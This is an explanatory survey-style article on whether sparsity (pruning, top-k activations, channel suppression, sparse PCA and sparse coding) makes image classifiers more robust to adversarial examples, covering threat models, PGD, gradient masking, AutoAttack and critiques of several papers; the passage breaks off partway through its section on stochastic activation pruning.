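# Sparsity as a source of adversarial robustness in neural networks: top-k activations, channel suppression, pruning and the cost of retraining

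## Adversarial examples, kinds of sparsity and how robustness is tested

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model still gives correct answers when somebody deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Neural networks that classify images have very little of it by default, and a change too faint for a person to notice can make them produce a wrong label. A network is sparse when many of the numbers in it are zero, either because somebody deleted connections or because most of its units output zero for a given input. Engineers mostly want sparsity because it saves memory and computation, but some researchers have found that it also makes networks harder to fool. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey that draws on more than 300 papers, cites seven that report this benefit. However, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found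 in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* that moderate sparsity helped but too much hurt, and they noted that two other groups had just reached opposite conclusions about the effect of deleting connections.

Part of the difficulty is that robustness is hard to measure. A defence can look strong merely because the attack was weak.

### The attacker's budget

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model produce a wrong output. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition, in which an input x′ is adversarial if it lies within a distance ε of a natural input x, under a chosen measure of distance, and the model misclassifies it. The distance ε, called the perturbation budget, must be small enough that the true label stays the same, since otherwise a different output could be correct.

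A digital photograph stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which programmers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 per pixel lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8 on the original scale. This limits the largest single change, which is called the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation. The other common choice is to limit the Euclidean norm, ℓ2, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

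The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms allow different attacks. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 colour values. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single value by 127 of its 255 steps, whereas an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 limits every change to eight steps. If the attacker changes all the values equally, the ℓ2 budget allows only about 2.3 steps per value, while the ℓ∞ budget still allows eight.

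*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, set these two budgets for CIFAR-10 and a tighter budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A score is hard to interpret without knowing which norm was used. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reported scores of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget and 87.28% under the ℓ2 budget, applying the same method each time to the best existing model for that norm.

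Real attackers do not limit themselves to changes that are small under a mathematical norm. Someone trying to get a malicious program past a detector cares only that the program still works. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too, so the artificial test is still worth passing.

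The budget is one part of a threat model, which also includes the attacker's goal (any wrong label or a specific one) and knowledge of the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs, which may include probabilities or only the label. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing in the white-box setting, following the principle from cryptography that nobody should rely on keeping an algorithm secret.

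### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned into the basis of a defence as well. It uses the loss L, the number that training tries to make small and that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image tells the attacker, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. One step under an ℓ∞ budget is

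xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where θ stands for the model's weights, y for the correct label and α for the step size. The operation Π is the projection: it pulls any value that has strayed outside the budget back to the edge. Suppose a colour value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, and the projection puts it back at 108. For an ℓ2 budget the attacker replaces the sign with the gradient scaled to length one, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε.

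Adversarial training runs this attack during training and teaches the network the right label for whatever comes out. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the worst permitted change δ for each image, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by adjusting the network's weights. In practice, PGD finds an approximate solution to the inner problem, and the trainer then makes an ordinary weight update using the altered images as the data. Training on CIFAR-10 used seven PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. The resulting network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same architecture with ordinary training reaches 95.2% on unaltered images.

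In their experiments, robust classification required much more capacity than ordinary classification, and small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image. This complicates any attempt to gain robustness by removing parts of a network.

### What a robustness score can and cannot establish

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute that exactly for networks of useful size. Croce and colleagues explain that the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This count gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack may have missed a change that would cause an error.

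*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is the best source for current figures. It compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models of matching architecture. The most robust model on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. This is far above 45.8%, but the model still misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack. Robust models also have lower clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average gap is 17.5 points, or 14.0 counting only the models for which Bunzel found an exact match. The most robust CIFAR-10 model uses MeanSparse, a sparsity method, but most of its robustness comes from the underlying adversarially trained network, which already had 73.71% robust accuracy.

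### Gradient masking

PGD needs an informative gradient to find adversarial examples. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient uninformative without removing the adversarial examples.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives one of the simplest examples of gradient masking. A staircase function, h(z) = ceil(255z)/255, is added to the output of an undefended classifier and rounds every score up to the next multiple of 1/255. Scores of 0.7312 and 0.7315, for example, both become 187/255. A tiny change to the image therefore leaves the rounded score unchanged, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD computes the sign of zero, adds nothing and stays at its starting point, so the classifier appears extremely robust. But it makes practically the same decisions as before on every image, including adversarial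 ones, and an attacker who takes the gradient from the version without rounding will find those immediately.

Masking can also arise by accident. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a thousand doesn't change their order, so the classifier makes the same decisions. But it pushes the probability of the winning class so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss, rounds to zero in floating-point arithmetic.

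*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on spoiled gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Where a defence contained a step without a usable derivative, the attacks ran the real network forwards and used a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient backwards. Where a defence used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many runs. One of the six was a sparsity defence by Dhillon and colleagues that dropped activations at random. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at a budget of 0.031, roughly 8/255.

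Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no budget limit fails on some images, though it could simply replace the picture.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget brings no more success.

The five signs do not cover every case of gradient masking, as Athalye and colleagues had said themselves. Other researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence did not mask gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argued against this inference, using defences that inject noise into the network as evidence.

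### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a test designed so that nobody can weaken it by choosing bad settings. It runs four attacks with fixed parameters and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these uses the cross-entropy loss. The other divides the gap between the correct class's score and its rival's by another gap between scores in the same output, so multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change the loss. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that flips the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that doesn't use gradients.

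Testing with a mixture of attacks matters because measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack. One CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 79.67% under PGD on the cross-entropy loss but only 41.16% under PGD on the ratio loss. Across 49 models from published papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, by more than ten points for 13 models and by more than thirty for eight.

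A fixed test still misses some weaknesses, and a defence invented later may happen to have one of them. RobustBench, which ranks models using AutoAttack, excludes models with zero gradients, models with random components and models that run an optimisation loop on each input, because no standard attack handles these reliably. It also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers the score more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result. Croce and colleagues added the warning after encountering a network with k-winners-take-all activations, which keep only the largest values in a layer.

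The remaining test is the adaptive attack, which somebody designs for a particular defence after studying how it works. Carlini and colleagues regard an evaluation without one as close to worthless. Even a sincere attempt at one may fall short. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they chose from major conferences, although nearly all had come with adaptive tests. They needed no new techniques, mostly just a simpler attack and a better-chosen loss. They concluded at the time that such attacks could not be automated. The people who propose a defence are also badly placed to break it, so a robustness result deserves more trust when outsiders have attacked the defence too.

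### What can be zero, and for how long

Hoefler and colleagues classify sparsity by how long the zeros last. Model sparsity changes the network itself, so the zeros are in the same places for every input. In ephemeral sparsity, the zeros are set separately for each input. Kinds of sparsity also differ in what is zero, which can be a single weight, a single activation (the output of one unit) or a whole channel.

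A small convolutional layer shows the difference. Let the input have two channels, each a grid of 4 by 4 numbers. The layer has three filters. Each filter holds 3 by 3 weights for each input channel, 18 in all, and slides over the input to produce one output channel of 2 by 2 numbers. The layer therefore has 54 weights and, for any given image, 12 activations. Here are invented activations for one image, with the four values of each channel in a row:

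| Treatment | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1, 0.3, −0.4, 1.2 | 0.2, −0.7, 0.5, 0.1 | −0.2, 1.7, 0.9, −1.1 |
| ReLU (negative values become zero) | 2.1, 0.3, 0, 1.2 | 0.2, 0, 0.5, 0.1 | 0, 1.7, 0.9, 0 |
| Top-k selection over the layer, k = 3 | 2.1, 0, 0, 1.2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1.7, 0, 0 |
| ReLU, then channel 2 scaled by 0.1 | 2.1, 0.3, 0, 1.2 | 0.02, 0, 0.05, 0.01 | 0, 1.7, 0.9, 0 |
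| Filter 2 deleted, then ReLU | 2.1, 0.3, 0, 1.2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1.7, 0.9, 0 |

ReLU, the most common activation function, already makes a layer somewhat sparse. Top-k selection goes further by keeping only the k largest values. The result depends on how the values are grouped. Keeping one value per channel instead of three per layer would have left 2.1, 0.5 and 1.7. Channel suppression scales down a channel judged harmful or unimportant, and in many designs the choice of channel depends on the image. Deleting filter 2 permanently removes its 18 weights and leaves channel 2 empty for every image.

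The table has no row for pruning single weights because its effect on the activations is harder to predict. If 27 of the 54 weights are set to zero, each output is still a sum over the remaining products, so all 12 activations may well be nonzero. A network with very sparse weights can have dense activations, and vice versa.

Guo and colleagues write a pruned weight matrix as W∘M, where M is a mask of zeros and ones that multiplies W entry by entry. They mark the active units with a diagonal matrix D(x), also of zeros and ones, which is the only one of the three matrices that depends on the input x.

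That dependence affects how robustness is tested. A fixed mask leaves the attacker with an ordinary network and ordinary gradients, whereas top-k selection can make outputs jump. In the table, the third-largest value is 1.2 and the fourth is 0.9. If a small change to the image pushes the fourth past the third, one output drops abruptly to zero and another jumps up from zero. ReLU has no such jump, since a unit switches off just as its value reaches zero. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) uses these jumps deliberately because they ruin the attacker's gradient. Other things being equal, high robust accuracy therefore calls for more suspicion in a top-k network than in a pruned one.

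Papers also define sparsity terms inconsistently. Xiao and colleagues use "sparsity ratio" for the share of activations that a layer keeps, γ, so a layer with N outputs keeps k = ⌊γN⌋ of them. In the table, γ is 0.25. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) uses the term for the share of zeros, which would make the same layer's ratio 0.75. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020) found that "Pruned%" means the fraction removed in some pruning papers and the fraction remaining in others. A network that retains a tenth of its weights can have a "compression ratio" of 10, 10% or 90%, depending on the author. "Share kept" and "pruning rate" are safer terms because a smaller share kept means a sparser layer, and a higher pruning rate means a sparser network.

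## Why sparsity might limit an attacker

The simplest case for sparsity comes from linear classifiers, which multiply each input value by a weight, add the products and decide by the sign of the total. An attacker can push that total in the wrong direction by changing any input value with a nonzero weight, so fewer nonzero weights leave fewer useful values to change. Whether this helps depends on how much the attacker can change the input and how much removing weights reduces the correct answer's lead.

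### A linear classifier under two budgets

The score can be written as w·x, where x is the image and w is the list of weights. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the most damaging attack changes every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Changing pixel i shifts the score by ε|wᵢ|, so the total shift is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

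Suppose two linear classifiers each have a weight vector with Euclidean norm 1. The dense one has 1,000 equal nonzero weights of 0.0316, which sum to 31.6. The sparse one has 10 equal nonzero weights of 0.316, which sum to 3.16. An attacker who can change each input value by up to ε = 8/255 can move the dense classifier's score by 0.99 and the sparse classifier's by 0.099. If both scores for an image start 0.5 on the correct side of the decision threshold, the attacker can change only the dense classifier's decision.

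The advantage disappears when the limit ε applies to the perturbation's Euclidean norm. The most damaging perturbation then points along w and moves the score by ε‖w‖₂, which is ε for both vectors. Against the sparse classifier, this perturbation changes only ten pixels.

The comparison also assumes that both classifiers start with the same score, but deleting weights may lower it. Suppose all pixels are equally informative, so each adds the size of its weight, multiplied by a constant *a*, to the score for the correct answer. The dense classifier then scores 31.6*a* and the sparse one 3.16*a*.

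| | 1,000 equal weights | 10 equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | 31.6 | 3.16 |
| Score change at 8/255 per pixel | 0.99 | 0.099 |
| Score change at a Euclidean budget of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score if all pixels are equally informative | 31.6a | 3.16a |
| Per-pixel change needed to flip that score | a | a |
| Euclidean change needed to flip that score | 31.6a | 3.16a |

In this case, sparsity doesn't help under the per-pixel budget, and it makes the classifier ten times easier to fool under the Euclidean budget. Sparsity can help against per-pixel changes only if the remaining pixels are more informative, on average, than the removed ones.

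Guo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They considered two equally common classes, each classified with accuracy t, and wrote μ₊ and μ₋ for the average correctly classified image of each class. The average Euclidean distance from an image to the decision boundary, counting misclassified images as zero, is

r₂ = (t/2) · w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖w‖₂

and the accuracy under a per-pixel attack satisfies

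r∞ ≤ (t/2) · w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / (ε‖w‖₁)

r₂ is largest when the weights are proportional to μ₊ − μ₋, which usually means a nonzero weight wherever the two averages differ. The right-hand side of the second formula is largest when all the weight is on the single pixel where the averages differ most. But this is only an upper limit on accuracy, so raising it doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. A similar pair of limits holds for more than two classes.

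Their experimental results were consistent with the theory. They used MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and trained ten linear classifiers to tell 1s from 7s and another ten to recognise all the digits. They then removed the smallest third of the remaining weights, retrained, and repeated this up to 16 times. As the weights became sparser, accuracy improved against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.1. The Euclidean distance needed to cause an error stayed level or fell slightly, and the fall began long before accuracy on unaltered images dropped. For 1s and 7s, the first round of pruning reduced the distance from 2.010 to 2.001.

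### Sparse principal components

The same arithmetic applies to a linear layer in front of a neural network. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the pixels of an image with a smaller number of weighted sums, chosen to preserve as much variation among the training images as possible. Each sum, or component, usually uses almost every pixel. Sparse PCA limits the total of the absolute weights, which forces most of them to zero.

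Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, compared dense and sparse components as a first stage for image classifiers. Their sparse components for MNIST kept about 5% of the weights, or roughly 39 of 784. The absolute weights of a component with Euclidean norm 1 can sum to at most √784 = 28 if it is dense, but only √39 ≈ 6.2 if it is sparse.

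Let W be the matrix of components and u the weights of a linear classifier that reads them. If m is the score's lead on the correct side of the boundary, no attack can change the decision as long as the budget stays below

m / ‖Wᵀu‖₁ per pixel, or m / ‖Wᵀu‖₂ in Euclidean norm.

Wᵀu is the combined classifier's weight vector over the original pixels, so these are the formulas from the previous example. For a nonlinear classifier, Steunou and colleagues used the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. The whole system's Lipschitz constant is at most the classifier's multiplied by W's.

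They argued that sparsity reduces sensitivity to both kinds of attack. This is plausible for the per-pixel budget, because each component has a smaller sum of absolute values. The argument fails for the Euclidean budget, because their definition of sparse PCA gives every component a norm of 1. A change along any one component therefore produces an output at least as long as the change itself, so the largest magnification by W cannot be below 1. In ordinary PCA it is exactly 1, because the components are also perpendicular. Sparse components need not be perpendicular, so their largest magnification may exceed 1.

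In the experiments, a small network with two hidden layers took between 100 and 200 components as input. Clean accuracy was almost the same with sparse components as with dense ones. Under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step of size ε, the sparse version stayed above 95% accuracy on MNIST at a per-pixel budget of ε = 0.1, while the dense version fell below 80%. At ε = 0.2, the sparse version still reached about 70%, while the dense version was close to random guessing. The difference was larger under 40-step PGD. A second task, distinguishing greyscale images of aeroplanes from those of frogs, gave a similar pattern at lower accuracies.

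Sparse PCA also did better than dense PCA under Euclidean attacks. The advantage was clear on the aeroplanes and frogs, but on MNIST it appeared only for larger changes. The bound on W cannot explain this, so the cause may be larger margins or a less sensitive network after the projection. The advantage was slight under the gradient-free Square Attack. All these networks had ordinary training and the only comparison was with dense PCA, so it remains unknown whether a sparse projection would make an adversarially trained network more robust.

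### Networks with several layers

A network with several layers has no single weight vector, but its Lipschitz constant plays a similar role. Suppose the correct class leads a rival by 2 points, and the difference between their scores has a Lipschitz constant of 4, meaning it can change by at most 4 points per unit of change in the image. An attack must then change the image by at least 0.5 to close the gap. The constant only has to hold near the original image, and it is often smaller there than across all inputs. The product of the layers' largest magnifications gives an upper limit on the constant.

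Guo and colleagues tried to show that pruning lowers this limit. They imagined deleting each weight in layer j at random with probability αⱼ, and proved that the expected local Lipschitz constant is at most

c · (1 − q)

where c depends on the weights before deletion and q grows with every αⱼ. The same form holds for per-pixel and Euclidean budgets, so on paper the nonlinear network gains from sparsity in both cases, unlike the linear one.

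The theorem is less useful than it looks because its gain comes from the chance that every unit in the last hidden layer is off. In the proof, 1 − q is an upper limit on the probability that at least one of those units remains active. If none does, the scores no longer depend on the image, so an attacker can't change them, but the network can't classify images either. At the moderate pruning rates that are practical, q is tiny in a network of ordinary width, so the theorem guarantees almost no improvement. It also doesn't account for pruning's effect on the correct class's lead.

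The experiments provide stronger evidence. Guo and colleagues pruned two small MNIST networks (LeNet-300-100 and LeNet-5) and two deeper CIFAR-10 networks (a VGG-style network and a 32-layer ResNet). In all four, robustness to both per-pixel and Euclidean attacks rose with the pruning rate up to a threshold and then fell.

To find where more sparsity hurts, they tested two heavily pruned networks already available online. LeNet-300-100 with 98.21% of its weights removed had 38.2% accuracy under FGSM, up from 26.6% for the dense version, but the average Euclidean change needed to fool it fell from 1.39 to 1.11. LeNet-5 with 99.07% removed did worse than its dense version on both measures, with accuracy falling from 78.9% to 67.9% and the distance from 2.72 to 1.74.

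They found a similar peak when they left the weights in place and penalised large activations during training. The share of zeros in this table refers to the units that feed the last layer:

| Network | Zero activations | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Average Euclidean change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 45% | 98.20% | 28.6% | 1.32 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 76% | 98.27% | 39.9% | 1.59 |
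| LeNet-300-100 | 95% | 97.96% | 21.0% | 1.14 |
| LeNet-5 | 51% | 99.11% | 73.9% | 2.78 |
| LeNet-5 | 97.5% | 99.19% | 77.3% | 3.17 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.6% | 99.10% | 67.4% | 2.08 |

Clean accuracy barely changes in any of these rows, so someone who checked only that number while making a network sparser would miss the loss of robustness. The best level of sparsity also differs greatly between the two networks, and 95% zeros is far too many for one but probably fine for the other.

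These figures come from attacks that are weak by later standards. FGSM takes one step, and the distances were measured with DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. Guo and colleagues noted that their ResNets resisted some DeepFool examples, which is suspicious because DeepFool has no limit on how much it can change the input. They also used two stronger attacks, a randomised version of FGSM and an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner. The results are good evidence that moderate sparsity makes an ordinary network somewhat harder to fool, but they cannot show that it improves a robust one, because none of the networks had adversarial training.

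### When the active units stay the same

With ReLU or top-k selection, an attacker may be able to change which units are active as well as how far each unit's value moves. If the attacker can't change which units are active, the layer behaves like a smaller linear layer made up of the active units alone, and only their weights can magnify the attack.

Top-k selection keeps the same units if the gap between the k-th largest value and the next is more than twice the largest change an attacker can make to any value. In the small layer from the previous section, with k = 3, the third-largest value was 1.2 and the fourth was 0.9, so the gap of 0.3 protects against changes smaller than 0.15. If the attacker can change each value by at most 0.1, for example, the third can fall to 1.1 and the fourth can rise to 1.0, and the same three units are still selected. If the attacker can change each pixel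 of the layer's input by at most ε, the largest change to any value is ε times the largest sum of absolute weights for any unit, so sparse weights also make the selection more stable.

However, top-k selection does not ensure that this gap is large. If a layer has 1,000 activations spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighbouring values differ by about 0.001, and moving two neighbours towards each other by slightly more than 0.0005 each can swap their order. The k-winners-take-all defence of Xiao and colleagues instead relies on frequent swaps to disrupt the gradient the attacker uses.

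Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, turned the stability argument into a guarantee for a different kind of model. Sparse coding describes an image as a combination of a few patterns, or atoms, from a learned dictionary D. The code z for an image x is the solution of

minimise over z: ½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second charges a price λ for using atoms. A linear classifier then reads the code.

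At the solution, every atom in use has an absolute correlation of exactly λ with the part of the image that the code leaves unexplained. An unused atom has an absolute correlation of at most λ, and the difference between λ and that correlation, its slack, measures how far the atom is from entering the code. If λ = 0.2, an atom whose correlation is 0.05 has a slack of 0.15. The encoder gap τₛ is the (s+1)-th smallest slack, so all but s of the atoms have a slack of at least τₛ.

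Sulam and colleagues proved that if the gap is more than twice the attacker's Euclidean budget ν, the code moves by at most ν/√(1 − ηₛ). The number ηₛ is zero when any s atoms are perpendicular to one another and approaches 1 as some of them become nearly redundant. The predicted class therefore cannot change as long as

ν ≤ min( τₛ/2, ρ√(1 − ηₛ)/c )

where ρ is the predicted class's lead over its nearest rival and c is the largest Euclidean distance between two classes' weight vectors. Suppose τₛ = 0.12, ρ = 0.3, ηₛ = 0.19 and c = 3. The first limit is 0.06 and the second is 0.09, so the guarantee reaches to 0.06. Computing ηₛ exactly is generally intractable, but the correlations between atoms give a safe upper limit on it. All the other quantities can be measured on the unaltered image.

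This guarantee is stronger evidence than surviving an attack, because it covers every change within the budget. On synthetic data, PGD changed no labels within the guaranteed distance, which was somewhat conservative. On 200 MNIST test images, a model with 256 atoms had certified accuracy (the share of images both classified correctly and covered by the guarantee) comparable to that of randomized smoothing. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of each image, so it needs much more computation, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

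The certified distance can never exceed λ/2, because no atom's slack can exceed λ. This limit was 0.1 and 0.15 for the two MNIST models, and the theory assumes images of length at most 1. A larger λ raises the limit but makes the code cruder and reduces accuracy. Sulam and colleagues found positive gaps on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 images but tested the full guarantee only on MNIST and synthetic data.

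*Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2022) extended the idea to ordinary ReLU networks. A ReLU unit that is off stays off until the attacker pushes its input up to zero. If the input is −0.6 and the unit's incoming weights have Euclidean norm 2, the attacker must change the previous layer's output by at least 0.3 in Euclidean norm to switch the unit on. For smaller changes, the unit's weights can be left out when calculating how much the layer magnifies an attack.

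Leaving more inactive units out of the calculation can lower the local Lipschitz constant, but the guarantee then holds only for perturbations small enough that none of those units can switch on. Muthukumar and Sulam search for the best compromise for each image. In a small MNIST network, at most half the units in any layer were active for any test image, and in typical settings the local constant was two to three times smaller than the global one. If the correct class's lead limits the guarantee, the certified distance grows by the same factor. This refinement is useful, but it does not make the network more robust. It mostly shows that the cruder calculation was too pessimistic.

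### Why heavy pruning can backfire

None of this explains why Guo and colleagues' networks became easier to fool at very high sparsity. One obvious cause is lost capacity, since a network with 1% of its weights may be unable to keep the classes far apart. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) proposed another cause in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, arguing that heavy pruning leaves the weight matrices badly conditioned.

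The condition number κ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any input, divided by the smallest. A matrix that leaves two input values unchanged has κ = 1. If the signal is 1 in the second value and the attacker adds 0.1 to the first, the disturbance is a tenth the size of the signal. If the matrix instead shrinks the second value to a hundredth and leaves the first alone, κ is 100. The signal falls to 0.01 while the disturbance stays at 0.1, ten times the size of the signal. The attacker's relative influence has grown a hundredfold, even though the matrix magnifies nothing and its Lipschitz constant is still 1. Pruning can have this effect by removing most of the weights that carry some part of the signal. If it removes every weight in a row or column, the smallest stretch can be zero and κ infinite.

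This is a sensible concern, but the theorem that Feng and colleagues offer in support adds little to it. They prove that

½ · L / ‖W‖ ≤ κ(W)

where L is the local Lipschitz constant of the difference between two class scores and ‖W‖ is the largest stretch. They conclude that κ must rise sharply as pruning shrinks ‖W‖. But L shrinks too. For a single linear layer, L is at most √2 times ‖W‖, so the left side never exceeds 0.71, while κ is at least 1 for every matrix by definition. The inequality is therefore true of dense and sparse matrices alike and says nothing about the effect of pruning. The proof reaches deeper networks only by treating them as one linear map.

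Their experiments are more informative. They pruned a large CIFAR-10 network, WideResNet-28-10, and trained it with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. One version had a penalty meant to keep the condition numbers low. Under AutoAttack, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 49.92% to 54.09% at a pruning rate of 90%, and from 45.61% to 53.54% at 95%. Increasing the pruning rate from 90% to 95% lowered robust accuracy by 4.3 points without the penalty and by about half a point with it.

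The penalty clearly helped, but perhaps not for the stated reason. It adds up the logarithm of each layer's squared Frobenius norm (the sum of its squared weights), so halving every weight would lower the penalty without changing the condition number. Feng and colleagues measured lower condition numbers in their networks than in those from two rival pruning methods, but smaller weights could account for some of the penalty's benefit. They also report that 90% pruning raised accuracy under PGD from 68.68% to 72.76% compared with no pruning, but their main results give 57.63% for the same architecture, dataset, attack and pruning rate. The two experiments used different forms of adversarial training, which is unlikely to explain a 15-point difference, so the claimed benefit over a dense network needs independent support.

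Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, made a more general case against some kinds of sparsity. What matters in their analysis is where the remaining weights are. Take a layer with 100 inputs and 100 units, and arrange its weights in three ways that all have the same Frobenius norm, 10:

| Arrangement | Nonzero weights | Largest absolute weight sum of any unit |
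|---|---|---|
| All weights equal to 0.1 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 10 weights of 0.316 in each of 100 units | 1,000 | 3.16 |
| 100 weights of 0.316 in each of 10 units | 1,000 | 31.6 |

The last column gives the factor by which a per-pixel change can move a single unit. Both sparse layers have a pruning rate of 90%, but their sensitivity depends on where the zeros are. Spreading them across all the units makes the layer about three times less sensitive than the dense one, the same kind of advantage the sparse linear classifier has, while emptying whole units and concentrating the weight in the rest makes it about three times more sensitive.

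In a simplified case where the dominant units have equal weight sums and everything else is negligible, the bound that Barsbey and colleagues derived for this sensitivity is

√(h · kᵣ) / kᵥ × Frobenius norm

where h is the layer's width, kᵣ the number of important weights per unit and kᵥ the number of important units. Fewer weights per unit lower the bound, and fewer units raise it. A similar bound covers Euclidean attacks on layers that stretch inputs mainly in a few directions, as low-rank matrices do.

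They tested this by training networks with increasing pressure to concentrate their weight in a few units or directions, then attacking them with AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack. Robust accuracy fell as concentration increased in fully connected networks, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. In a small MNIST network, the attacks also lined up more closely with the directions that the first layer stretched most. Adversarial training raised robustness overall, but the concentrated networks remained less robust than the others. Concentration also made the networks more vulnerable to universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many different images. Increasing the overall size of the weights did not have this effect.

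Most of these comparisons used networks that were ready for pruning but had not been pruned. When Barsbey and colleagues removed filters from adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, the concentrated network performed much better than the ordinary one at high pruning rates, but it did not beat the unpruned ordinary network at any pruning rate. Keeping the largest filters closer in size and letting the pruning rate vary between layers recovered some of the lost performance.

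Holding the Frobenius norm fixed, as in the table and several of the experiments, also removes one way sparsity could help. Deleting weights normally shrinks the norm, which by itself reduces sensitivity. Barsbey and colleagues tested this with a standard penalty that shrinks the weights while concentrating them in fewer units. These two changes had opposite effects on robustness, which fell once the concentration became strong enough.

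## Keeping only the largest activations in a layer

Pruning fixes which parts of a network are zero. Another approach is to choose the zeros separately for each image, by keeping only the largest activations in each layer. Two early defences were based on this idea. One chose activations at random, favouring larger ones, and the other strictly kept the largest. Both appeared to make networks much harder to fool, but their robust accuracy fell to zero or almost zero once other researchers designed attacks for them.

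### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, treated attack and defence as a zero-sum game. The best strategy in such a game is generally partly random, because an opponent can prepare for a predictable move. They therefore built a network that drops a different random selection of activations each time it runs.

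The lottery favours large activations. If a layer's activations are h₁, …, hₙ, a single draw picks activation j with probability

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / (|h₁| + … + |hₙ|)

The network makes r draws, and the same activation can come up more than once. Every activation that comes up at least once survives, and the others become zero. The chance of surviving is 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ, and the network divides each survivor by this chance. The division makes up for the runs in which the activation is missing, so its average over many runs equals its original value. Here is the calculation for a layer with four activations and four draws:

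| Activation | Chance in one draw | Chance of surviving | Value if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50% | 94% | 2.13 |
| 1.0 | 25% | 68% | 1.46 |
| 0.6 | 15% | 48% | 1.26 |
| 0.4 | 10% | 34% | 1.16 |

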